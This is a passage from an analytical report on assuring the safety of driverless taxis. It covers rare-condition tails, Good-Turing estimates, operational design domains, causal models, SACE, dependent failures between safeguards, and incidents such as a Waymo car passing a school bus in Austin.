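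The company then retrains its software and prevents 95% of the crashes from common conditions. The total falls from 3 to 1.1 crashes per ten million miles, and rare conditions now cause 91% of them. To halve the total again, the company would have to deal with about 550 of the rare conditions. A taxi that drives 300 kilometres a day would meet each of these about once in 150 years.

The company's 200 taxis cover ten million miles in about nine months and meet roughly 630 of the 1,000 rare conditions at least once. The company can work on all 630 if it notices every encounter, but it finds about one in that time if it learns only from crashes. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) calls learning only from crashes "drive/fail/fix" and warns that it may never make a car acceptably safe.

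The tail could also be much longer. If it contained 100,000 rare conditions that each occurred once in a billion miles, the crash rate would be the same, but even a company that noticed everything would discover only about 1% of them in nine months of driving. Nobody knows which of these tails a real city has.

Koopman and Widen therefore object to ISO 21448's assumption that developers can find and deal with enough scenarios before release. ISO 21448 is the standard for hazards that arise without a fault. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough scenarios may cost too much, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good. Koopman thinks that robotaxis are easily a decade away from handling enough rare cases by themselves, if they ever do.

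That forecast is a personal judgement, and the arithmetic behind the worry counts conditions one at a time, although one repair may deal with many. If the 1,000 rare conditions fall into 20 classes, and a rule such as "slow down near anything unidentified" covers a whole class, the rare conditions are about as manageable as the common ones. But a repair may fail even for a common condition. Koopman cites a *Wired* report that a school district tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

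### Estimating the chance of something new

The company can't count the conditions it has never met, but it can estimate how often it will meet a new one. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, needs only a log of past observations:

probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁/*n*,

where *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. Suppose the company sorts 20,000 requests for help by cause, and 300 of the causes occur only once. The chance that the next request has a new cause is then about 300/20,000, or 1.5%. With 400 requests a day, the assistants should expect about six new causes daily.

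This works because tomorrow's first request is in much the same position as a request removed from the log, provided that tomorrow is like the days in the log. The removed request's cause would be new to the remaining requests in 300 cases out of 20,000.

First, the estimate can mislead when that proviso does not hold. The formula assumes independent observations from a situation that stays the same. A summer log gives no estimate for icy roads. If one flooded underpass produces 60 requests in an evening, the flood no longer counts as a cause that occurred once, although the company has met only one flood.

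The result also depends on how finely the company divides the causes. No cause would ever be new if the only categories were "obstacle" and "no obstacle", and every request would be new if the company recorded every detail. A sensible rule is to separate two causes when the taxi should respond to them differently, and to settle the categories before counting.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea to categories with too few examples. They estimate the probability that a machine-learning system in use will encounter a category with fewer than, say, five examples in its data. They report about 95% for both wearable motion-sensor data and a set of 275 hospital admissions, and conclude that such blind spots are a general problem.

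The 95% is weak evidence for that. Pal and colleagues calculated it from the raw shares in each sample instead of the Good-Turing formula, and raw shares give an unseen category a probability of zero. The figure also depends heavily on how finely they divided the categories. They sorted the 275 admissions by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code, so many codes would have fewer than five patients just because the sample is small. For the motion sensors, their estimate rose as they divided 14 activities into 44 and then 78 states, and the 95% comes from a still finer division.

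When a taxi drives past a new kind of hazard without recognising it, the encounter is missing from the log of requests for help because the taxi sends no request.

Finally, the formula measures frequency, not harm. Koopman compares severe crashes to the Powerball jackpot, which has odds of about 1 in 292 million. A sample of a million tickets almost certainly doesn't contain a jackpot winner, and a Good-Turing estimate from that sample would correctly put the chance of an unseen kind of prize close to zero. Yet a jackpot of $292 million adds about a dollar to the average ticket's winnings. Pal and colleagues propose a version that weights each category by the harm it can do, but nobody can assign a weight to a hazard they haven't thought of.

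### Drawing a boundary with an ODD

The company can't list everything in an open environment, but it can try to keep the system out of most of that environment. Gansch and Adee class a restricted operational design domain (ODD) as a way to prevent uncertainty, and they would try prevention before tolerance. Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, an ODD may limit weather, place and time of day, and may also require certain road or traffic features to be present or absent.

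Limits are most useful when a car can measure them. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) gives such limits for a car that parks itself. For example, it defines heavy rain as at least 0.77 centimetres an hour and the worst class of fog as visibility below 60 metres. It uses the vocabulary of OpenODD, an industry format that lets computers check an ODD for consistency.

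With an ODD, the company can replace the claim that the taxis are safe in this city with the claims that they are safe under the stated conditions and that they remain safe if those conditions stop holding. This helps because a company whose taxis never drive in snow needs far less evidence about snow. But the marching band can still appear within the limits on area, speed and weather, so the environment inside the ODD is still open, though smaller than the city.

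The description may also leave out something important. Hawkins and colleagues imagine an office robot whose ODD includes "walls" but doesn't mention that some are glass, which a laser sensor may not detect. An ODD for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area may include "people" without distinguishing children from adults. Adding detail prevents such omissions, but each added factor multiplies the number of combinations to analyse.

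The taxi may also fail to detect that it has left its ODD. In older systems, noticing this was often a person's job. A pilot, for example, is supposed to keep out of extreme weather. Koopman and Widen point out that an autonomous vehicle has to enforce its own limits, and that machine learning is poor at recognising relevant differences that the training data didn't capture. For instance, if the training data included too few people in yellow clothing, the software might not recognise a road worker in yellow as a person.

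Even an anticipated limit can be hard to detect. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow. When rain turns to sleet and then to snow, the robot has no clear point at which to stop. If a taxi with the same limit is travelling at 45 miles an hour and needs 30 seconds to establish that sleet has become snow, it drives about 600 metres outside its ODD.

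Sometimes a car has no sensor for an environmental limit, such as the heaviest rain it can drive in, and engineers have to use a substitute. They might set the rain limit at the point where the car's automatic wipers switch to fast. That is acceptable if the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the true limit. The safety case then needs evidence about the wiper sensor, which its maker probably designed for comfort. Engineers can build in a similar margin elsewhere, for example by setting a wind limit of 12 kilometres an hour for a drone that can fly in 15.

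A submersible that notices it has sunk too deep can rise again, but a driverless taxi that notices a flash flood can't end it. The taxi can pull over or stop in its lane, which may block a fire engine. By the time Koopman and Widen wrote, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 cases of driverless taxis interfering with its work, none of which definitely led to an injury.

The taxis also change the environment that the ODD describes. Pedestrians who learn that the taxis always give way may start to step out in front of them, so a survey of pedestrian behaviour from before the launch may no longer be accurate.

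Koopman and Widen would remove the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, so that nobody can disclaim responsibility for what happens outside the ODD. Hawkins and colleagues keep the phrase and add a separate branch to the argument for operation outside the ODD. In practice, both approaches require the company to show what a taxi does outside its ODD. The second makes it easier to see which evidence supports which claim.

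### Lists, Bayesian networks and causal models

A structured list of attributes and limits is the simplest way to describe an environment. It supports claims that people can check by comparing numbers, for example that a trip took place in permitted weather or that the tests included every class of fog. It can't show how likely the conditions are to occur together, or how much each one affects the taxi.

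Engineers can refine the limits with data, but they need to interpret the results carefully. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used simulated drives to learn rules for when the parking car is within its ODD. One rule allows a fairly fast drive in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and forbids it when visibility is better. Clear air doesn't make a drive more dangerous, so the rule probably reflects a coincidence in the simulations.

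A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. In the parking example, the car measures the light, the rain and its own speed, and the network calculates how likely the object detector is to work correctly under those conditions. The network can therefore support a claim about a combination of conditions that the company has rarely tested, as long as the tables and arrows are right.

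An ordinary Bayesian network can't show what will happen if somebody changes something. Suppose the company wants to know whether to brighten its camera pictures. The weather is clear 80% of the time and rainy the rest. Two-thirds of scenes are bright and the others are dim, and the detector's miss rates are as follows:

| | Bright scenes | Dim scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 3% | 2% |
| Rain | 12% | 10% |
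| Share of these scenes with clear weather | 95% | 50% |
| Overall miss rate | 3.45% | 6% |

The detector misses fewer people in bright scenes overall, although brightness makes it worse in both kinds of weather. Bright scenes look better only because they usually occur in clear weather. To find the effect of brightening every picture, the analyst has to keep the weather as it is:

P(miss | do(bright)) = P(miss | bright, clear) × P(clear) + P(miss | bright, rain) × P(rain).

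The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. The result is 0.03 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2, or 4.8%. Dimming every picture would give 3.6%, which is below the current rate of 4.3%, so the company should dim the pictures, although the overall miss rates suggest the opposite.

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, work through a similar case with illustrative data. A designer who relied on the correlation would choose high brightness and raise the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while one who used the causal calculation would choose medium brightness and lower it to 5.39%. The causal calculation is possible because the arrows in their Bayesian network run from causes to effects. They prefer to have experts draw the arrows and to take the probabilities from data, because experts' numerical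 estimates tend to be biased.

In work from the University of York, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) go further in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*. A world model is an AI system's internal representation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict what will happen next. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that prediction isn't enough for a safety case. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but the engineer needs to know how worsening visibility affects safety.

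The York models therefore combine causes and probabilities with explicit rules about the conditions for safe operation. An engineer can use them to trace a requirement, such as a lower speed in fog, to the hazard that makes it necessary, and to choose what the car should monitor on the road. Zou and colleagues give examples from autonomous driving.

Causal models can support the strongest claims of the three, including claims about conditions that the company intends to change, but they also depend most on having the correct structure. If the analyst in the brightness example forgets to include the weather, the same calculation will lead them to recommend brighter pictures, and nothing in the result will reveal the mistake. Analysts can use data to fill in the tables, but often can't use it to find out which arrows are missing.

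### SACE and its railway version

SACE, the York guidance, sets out how to collect this material into a safety case. It has eight stages, which developers repeat as they learn more. For the taxi company, they would look like this:

1. Operating context. The company defines what the taxis do by themselves, the conditions in which they do it, and the scenarios they may meet there. SACE's term for the stated conditions is "operational domain model", which corresponds to the ODD.
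2. Hazardous scenarios. At each decision, analysts compare what is really there with what the software has registered. At a roundabout, a taxi that fails to register a cyclist may enter and hit her. A taxi that registers a cyclist who isn't there may stop suddenly, and the car behind may hit it.
3. Safe operating concept. The company writes rules for safe behaviour, such as keeping enough distance to react if the car in front brakes. It records the assumptions behind each rule, including how slippery the road may be.
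4. Safety requirements. Engineers break the rules down into requirements for each part of the system without losing their intent.
5. Design. They justify the design at each level of detail.
6. Hazardous failures. They look for new ways to fail that the design itself has introduced.
7. Operation outside the context. They show how a taxi recognises the boundary of its ODD, how it crosses it, and what it does on the other side.
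8. Verification. They test and analyse whether the system meets its requirements.

The seventh stage is the least familiar from conventional safety cases. Analysts consider four states, based on whether the system is inside its ODD and whether it is operating autonomously, and examine each transition between them. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a ship designed to steer itself only in wide channels. The ship may keep control after the channel becomes too narrow, or hand over in open water when the crew isn't ready.

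Most of the doubt about an open environment arises in the first stage. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that some scenarios within the ODD will be unlisted, and they want developers to show that there are few. They suggest expert reviews, simulations and comparison with field data. Field data give the most direct check. The company can count how many real encounters match no listed scenario, then use the Good-Turing estimate to judge how often new ones will appear.

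SACE covers work before deployment, on one autonomous system at a time, and assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". It leaves the rest to other guidance, including York's separate guidance on developing machine-learning components.

Hunter and colleagues adapted SACE for railways in work that Siemens Mobility supported. Their method, SACRED, is meant for systems that exist only as a concept. Their example is a hypothetical driverless light railway in Berlin whose trains use front-mounted cameras to detect obstacles. The method has seven steps: test the concept and define its operating domain, identify hazards, capture requirements, classify the hazards, plan for failures, compare the design with available technology, and write the safe operating concept.

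In the second step, analysts label each hazard as physical or digital. A person on the track is a physical hazard, while an error in how the computer represents that person is a digital one. This resembles the distinction between the first stage of uncertainty and the later two. In the third step, analysts may interview train drivers and read incident reports to learn how people already deal with these hazards. If they discover a new hazard, they revise the operating domain and repeat the second and third steps.

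None of the seven steps deals separately with operation outside the domain, a significant omission for a train, which can't steer round a problem. Hunter and colleagues call their account introductory and leave the details of the physical and digital labels to later work. Still, a railway benefits from starting the analysis early. If it shows that a camera can't see a trespasser beyond a curve in time for the train to stop, the railway can fence that stretch before it buys any trains. The taxi company can rarely fence a street, so it has to slow its taxis there or exclude the street from the ODD.

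## How the uncertainties combine

The taxi company's reviewers have separate findings about the driving software, the assistants, the equipment and the streets, but they have to sign one safety case. According to the second premise, the doubts compound, so the whole is more doubtful than it appears when the parts are reviewed separately. "Compound" may mean that small doubts add up, that failures happen together, that one unknown fact affects several estimates, or that the parts together do something none of them does alone. These effects are calculated differently and need different remedies.

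### Many small doubts

Suppose the reviewers are 95% confident in each of their four supporting claims, and the top claim needs all four. Each claim then has a 5% chance of being false. If no two of them can be false together, the chance that at least one is false is 20%, which leaves 80% confidence in the top claim, the lowest possible value. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.95^4, or 81%. If they coincide completely, so that either all four claims are false or none is, it is 95%.

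A reviewer who reads four reports, each supporting its claim with 95% confidence, and signs the top claim with 95% confidence has therefore assumed the most favourable case. With 20 such claims, the guaranteed minimum confidence in the top claim falls to zero. Confidence falls to 36% if the doubts are independent, but stays at 95% in the most favourable case.

Overlap between doubts helps here because the top claim depends on every supporting claim being true. Overlap is harmful for a safeguard and its backup because the backup is useful only if it works when the safeguard fails.

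Doubt accumulates in conventional engineering too, but engineers can often test a conventional part until little doubt remains. If they have 99.99% confidence in each of a hundred claims, they can have at least 99% confidence in all of them together. The taxi company can't be that confident about how pedestrians will behave next year, so accumulation matters more for its service, but only because of the first premise. Reviewers can also easily allow for accumulation. To guarantee 95% confidence in four claims together, they need 98.75% confidence in each.

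### Failures that happen together

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the software in a test car fails dangerously once in 10,000 trips and the safety driver misses 1% of failures. Multiplying the two gives one unhandled failure in a million trips. But the 1% may come from drills in daylight, while the software fails mostly on wet nights, when the driver can't see much either. If the driver misses half of the failures that actually occur, the rate is one in 20,000 trips, 50 times higher.

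Both original figures could be correct. The error is in the multiplication, because the probability that both fail is

P(software fails) × P(driver misses it, given that the software fails),

and the drills did not measure the second factor. Long periods without a failure also make people less ready to act, so better software may increase the second factor while it reduces the first.

The same thing happens between pieces of equipment. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed its first car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. They warn against treating rain and road grip as separate risks, because rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance. A slippery road can likewise defeat both the steering and the emergency stop meant to protect passengers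 when the steering fails.

Some shared causes are inside the car. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays sensor data before the computer combines it, and calibration errors that shift where the computer places objects. Each sensor may still appear healthy, so checking sensors one at a time won't detect the problem.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

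Two safeguards can have dependent failures even when nothing connects them. For example, separately written versions of a program can fail together more often than they would by chance. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the best-known experiment on this, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of a program from two universities and ran each on a million test cases.

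Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already put the explanation, that some inputs are harder than others, into a formula. They imagine all the programs that teams might write for a task. The difficulty θ(*x*) of an input *x* is the share of those programs that fail on it. Two programs chosen independently both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². But nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

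average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the rate expected under independence. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with an invented task that has five possible inputs. No program fails on the most common input, which makes up 99% of use. On the other four inputs, 10%, 60%, 70% and 30% of programs fail, respectively. A single program then fails on 0.58% of occasions. Two programs fail together on 0.37% of occasions, or about once in 270, whereas they would do so only about once in 30,000 if their failures were independent.

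Adding programs doesn't always help either. A majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single program on inputs where more than half of all programs fail. In the same example, a vote among three programs fails 0.63% of the time by Eckhardt and Lee's formula, slightly more often than one program alone.

The teams can try to avoid shared difficulties by working in different ways, for example with different programming languages or test methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Each method, A or B, now has its own difficulty for each input, and

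average of θ_A θ_B = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Unlike variance, it can be negative, so two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose a camera-based detector fails in 10% of encounters in deep darkness and a laser-based one fails in 10% of encounters in thick fog. Each condition accounts for 1% of encounters, and the two conditions never occur together. If neither detector fails in other conditions, each fails once in 1,000 encounters. Independent failures at that rate would coincide once in a million encounters, but these detectors never fail together.

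Real safeguards are seldom so well matched. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, know of no way to claim a negative association with high confidence for a particular system. Still, diversity usually helps. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, groups of three programs deciding by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were considerably worse than some single programs. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 occasions are therefore probably better than one, but nobody can assume that both will fail on the same occasion only once in a million.

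### One unknown fact behind two safeguards

Suppose the taxi has a pedestrian detector and a separate guard that should brake if the detector misses someone. The makers of both bought training pictures from the same supplier, and nobody has checked whether the pictures leave out people in certain postures. With illustrative numbers, the reviewers' beliefs look like this:

| The pictures | Reviewers' probability | Each safeguard fails | Both fail |
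|---|---|---|---|
| Have the gap | 10% | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 10,000 |
| Don't have the gap | 90% | 1 time in 10,000 | 1 time in 100 million |

The failures are independent within each row, so the last column is the square of the one before it. The expected failure rate of each safeguard is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or 0.00109. A reviewer who squares this gets a joint failure rate of about 0.12 in 100,000.

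That calculation treats the two safeguards as if a separate unknown fact determined each of them. Here the same fact determines both, so their failure rates rise and fall together. The covariance is then the variance of a single rate:

0.1 × 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.0001)² ≈ 0.88 in 100,000.

Adding this to 0.12 gives an expected joint failure rate of about 1.0 in 100,000, more than eight times the reviewer's figure.

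Eckhardt and Lee's equation has the same form, but in their model the difficulty changes with every input, whereas here the hidden fact is the same for every trip and every car. Over a million occasions when the fleet needs the safeguards, the company should expect about 100 joint failures if the gap exists and almost certainly none if it doesn't, so the average of ten describes neither case. Statistical tests of the fleet's records wouldn't show the safeguards failing together more often than chance predicts, because the dependence is in what the reviewers know.

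One advantage of a shared unknown fact is that evidence about one safeguard is also evidence about the other. If the detector passes 300 representative tests without a failure, the probability of the gap falls from 10% to about 0.6%, and the expected joint failure rate falls to about 0.06 in 100,000, even though nobody has tested the guard. Checking the supplier's pictures directly might take a week. This kind of compounded uncertainty can therefore be large but still resolvable, if somebody notices the shared fact.

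Littlewood and Povyakalo ask what reviewers can claim if they don't know how their doubts are related. They consider a complex safeguard with a backup so simple that it may contain no fault. If reviewers knew the probability that the complex safeguard fails when needed and the probability that the backup contains a fault, the product would be an upper limit on the probability that both fail when needed, because at worst a faulty backup fails every time the complex safeguard does.

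In practice, the reviewers are unsure of both numbers. Suppose they are 95% confident that the first is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that the second is below 1 in 100. Multiplying these limits gives 1 in 10 million. But if nothing else is known, they can guarantee only that the expected failure rate is at most about 1 in 20, because they may be wrong about both numbers in the same 5% of cases, and in those cases both numbers could be as high as 1.

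Littlewood and Povyakalo call this limit very conservative, and real reviewers usually know more. If they are also certain that the first number is no higher than 1 in 1,000 and the second no higher than 1 in 10, the limit improves to 1 in 100,000, which is useful but still 100 times the simple product.

### Hazards that no part has by itself

Analysing each part separately misses some hazards because they arise only when the parts interact. For example, a parked van might block a driverless taxi's view at a junction. The software requests help and moves the car slowly forward to get a clearer view. A remote assistant opens the call, sees the car moving, concludes that the problem is solved and closes the call. The software treats the closed call as confirmation that the way is clear, and the car pulls out.

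The software met its requirements, the assistant's conclusion would have been right on most days, and the radio link worked. Testing each separately would find no fault. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call such an event a systemic failure, meaning a system-level failure that comes from interactions between components or between the system and its environment.

They connect such failures with complex systems, which they define as systems with emergent behaviour. Emergent behaviour arises from interactions between the parts, but nobody would predict it from knowing only the parts and their interactions. One example is a traffic jam that forms on a motorway without an accident or roadworks.

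*Safety, complexity and automated driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) explains why automated driving is prone to compounded uncertainty. The uncertainties in the street, the sensors and the software's interpretation form a loop, because other road users react to the car's movements and the sensors then observe those reactions. An error at one point can affect everything that follows.

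They also found a conflict between two sets of British rules. On some motorways, a red X above a lane means that vehicles must leave it. The rules then proposed for automated lane-keeping systems did not mention these signs or require a car to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore meet every proposed requirement and still stay in a closed lane.

Responsibility for finding such conflicts is often unclear. McDermid (2024) distinguishes systems designed as a whole, such as aircraft, from ad hoc ones such as road traffic, which have several partial "controlling minds" and no overall control. The taxi company controls its cars and its office, but not the van driver, the highway authority or a rival's taxis.

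Burton and McDermid's definition of a complex system, in which nobody can predict emergent behaviour from the parts and their interactions, is stricter than these examples require. No analysis before deployment would find such behaviour, but anyone who read the two sets of motorway rules side by side could have found the red X problem. Many interactions that engineers call emergent could probably be found in the same way. They are unknown gaps while each team studies only its own part, and become known when somebody studies the combination.

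Older methods of hazard analysis are poorly suited to this work. Failure modes and effects analysis starts with a fault in a component and traces its consequences. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and traces it back, usually to component faults. At the junction with the van, no component was faulty. Burton and McDermid consider these methods insufficient for such systems and turn to Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control.

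An analyst who uses STPA first names the losses to prevent, such as a taxi hitting someone, and the hazardous states that can lead to them. The next step is a diagram of who or what controls what. In the taxi service, managers decide how many assistants are on duty, assistants advise the software, and the software controls the brakes. Information returns in the other direction. For each command, the analyst then asks four questions:

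- What if nobody gives the command when the situation needs it?
- What if someone gives it in a situation where it is dangerous?
- What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- What if it stops too soon or goes on too long?

Finally, the analyst looks for reasons each dangerous case might occur, including wrong beliefs about what another part is doing. If "close the call" is in the diagram, the second question leads the analyst to the accident at the junction. The company can prevent it by requiring a separate "clear to proceed" message before the car pulls out.

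STPA gives no probabilities. Its results also depend on what analysts include in the diagram, and those who regard closing a call as office housekeeping will leave it out. The complexity literature doesn't quantify how much risk comes from interactions either. Burton and colleagues argue from case analyses, which show that such failures occur but not how common they are.

### How three sensors can reduce the doubt

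Combining parts can also make a system easier to assure than any single part. BMW relied on this for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives on motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour while the driver looks away, but hands control back when it reaches its limits.

Werling and colleagues explain the principle with numbers chosen for clarity. A camera, a laser sensor and a radar each check for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Zero misses don't show that a sensor is perfect, so the engineers estimate each miss rate as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

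*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about one in 91,000. To get the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, the engineers would need roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure. The design reduces the data they need by a factor of about 100.

The reduction in testing grows as the target gets stricter. For another hazard, a vehicle stuck between two lanes, Werling and colleagues set a provisional limit of five failures in 10 million encounters. To show that the whole system meets this limit, testers would need about two million encounters without a failure. By the formulas Werling and colleagues give, 2,450 encounters without a miss by any sensor would be enough, about 800 times fewer.

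This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that one encounter in 10,000 involves a condition that blinds two of the sensors at once. The system then fails about ten times as often as the estimate of one in 91,000. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 encounters includes the condition, so they would probably not reveal the problem. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that such conditions occur less than once in 100,000 encounters takes about 300,000 encounters, more than the whole-car test that the design was supposed to avoid. Littlewood and Povyakalo say more generally that measuring the dependence directly seems as hard as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

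The case for independence therefore has to come mostly from engineering. Werling and colleagues train the networks for the three sensors on separate data and check the shared software tools for errors. On a test track, they vary conditions such as speed and rain to see which affect the sensors. They accept that using different types of sensor reduces common influences but does not remove them. For instance, radar and laser sensors can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from its background.

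They also put the shared influences they know about into a Bayesian network. In their worked example of the vehicle between two lanes, the first calculated rate of severe injury was about seven times the limit for all hazards together. Driving faster shortened the detection distance of all three sensors and lengthened the braking distance, so they limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. The numbers are again illustrative, but the example shows that engineers can often reduce a shared cause once they have identified it, although the network leaves out causes that nobody has identified.

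Berk (2017) found that majority voting makes it feasible to assess sensors by test driving if their errors are only weakly dependent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports that neural networks trained for the same task made correlated errors even when their training data and designs differed. Giving them data from different sensors reduced the correlation, but not enough to achieve the full reduction in test data. A review of validation methods, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), concludes that engineers must either verify independence or include the dependence in their statistical model.

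### When the doubts really compound

Doubt accumulates whenever the top claim depends on several uncertain claims and has no fallback if one of them is false. The combined doubt is at most the sum of the separate doubts, so reviewers can ignore the accumulation if that sum is small.

If two safeguards' failures are dependent, somebody should be able to name a cause that makes one fail and also weakens the other, and it should be more specific than "the system is complex". The company can also measure the dependence if it has enough failures to study. If it replays 200 real misses by the pedestrian detector and the guard catches 190 of them, the guard misses about 5% of what the detector misses. The company can then multiply the detector's miss rate by 5% to estimate how often both fail, without assuming independence, as long as future misses resemble the 200.

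Even when failures are dependent, the dependence may add little risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) simulates a car whose decisions are more likely to be wrong when its perception has failed. With the chosen parameters, these double failures hardly affect safety, because most accidents happen when the car detects the hazard correctly and then makes a bad decision. For illustration, suppose perception fails in 1 of 10,000 hazards, and the car decides wrongly 1 time in 10 after such a failure and 1 time in 1,000 otherwise. A wrong decision is 100 times as likely after a perception failure, but double failures make up only about 1% of wrong decisions. Dependence matters most when the safety case relies on a backup to make a frequent failure harmless.

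To detect shared ignorance, reviewers can ask whether learning that one safeguard was much worse than they had thought would also make them think worse of the other. If it would, perhaps because the same simulator produced the evidence for both, they shouldn't multiply the two estimates. If the evidence comes from separate sources and no common assumption connects them, the uncertainties may not compound.

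An interaction is a demonstrated hazard when somebody can describe the sequence of events that leads to harm, as with the close call. Until then, it is a suspicion. The suspicion is more serious if nobody has tested or analysed the parts together, but that alone doesn't justify adding much risk to the estimate.

Reviewers who can't tell how two safeguards are related can still assume something between independence and the worst imaginable case. In *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, Bishop and Strigini study how bad the dependence between two programs could be when reviewers know only part of how difficulty varies across inputs. If reviewers know only the average failure rate of each program, the worst case is that both always fail on the same inputs, so the second program adds nothing. Knowing which conditions are difficult, and how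 common they are, can rule out some of the worst possibilities.

By these tests, the second premise is often true of the taxi service, but not of every pair of parts. Rain affects the cameras, the brakes and the picture the assistant sees. Every car runs the same software, and a surge of calls affects all the assistants at once. But a worn brake pad has little to do with an assistant's misunderstanding of a police officer's gesture.

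Conventional systems can also fail from shared causes. At Fukushima, one wave flooded the backup generators when the plant needed them. Engineers could have put generators on higher ground, out of the wave's reach, but the taxi company can't stop the same weather from affecting its cameras, brakes and assistants.

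## Three incidents in which the parts failed together

The accident at the junction with the parked van is fictional, but something similar happened in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. About three weeks earlier, a power cut in San Francisco had caused a surge in calls of a kind that doesn't show up in a company's logs from ordinary days. In an older case, in Tempe, Arizona, someone died.

### A school bus in Austin

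Drivers in Texas must stop when they approach a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives a preliminary account of how a Waymo car passed a school bus on 12 January.

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past on the Waymo car's side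 of the road, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

A plausible safety case for this service would claim that assistants give sound advice, and here the advice was wrong. It would probably also claim that the software disregards dangerous advice, as Waymo and six other companies told Senator Markey, but this car followed the advice.

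These two failures are unlikely to be independent. The car sent the prompt because its software had not resolved the question, so assistants mostly see scenes that are difficult for the software. If those scenes are also difficult for people viewing them through a car's cameras, the average quality of advice over all calls overstates its quality on the calls that matter. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". One guess is that the cars driving past made it look as if the bus wasn't loading.

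The parts also interacted, much as in the closed call at the fictional junction. The prompt was about a fact, but the car treated the answer as clearance to go. A "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off, and neither was true.

If Waymo had tested the software alone, it would have found that the car stops for the bus and sends a sensible question. Testing the assistants alone might have revealed the problem, but only if they were shown the pictures that the software really sends. Only a test of the two together would show what the car does after a wrong "No". Forty days before the incident, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had already asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria for letting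 a car proceed.

### The recall before it

NHTSA was asking because Waymo cars had, for a different reason, been passing school buses since September. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, traces the problem to two features of the driving software. An older one made a car move on if it was obstructing a priority vehicle, such as a bus. The other, in a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, so the car drove on.

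The older feature had never caused this behaviour before, and a better prediction method sounds like an improvement. The hazard came from combining the two, and both were part of the driving software. A company that looks for interactions only between its software, people, equipment and streets would therefore miss interactions within the software.

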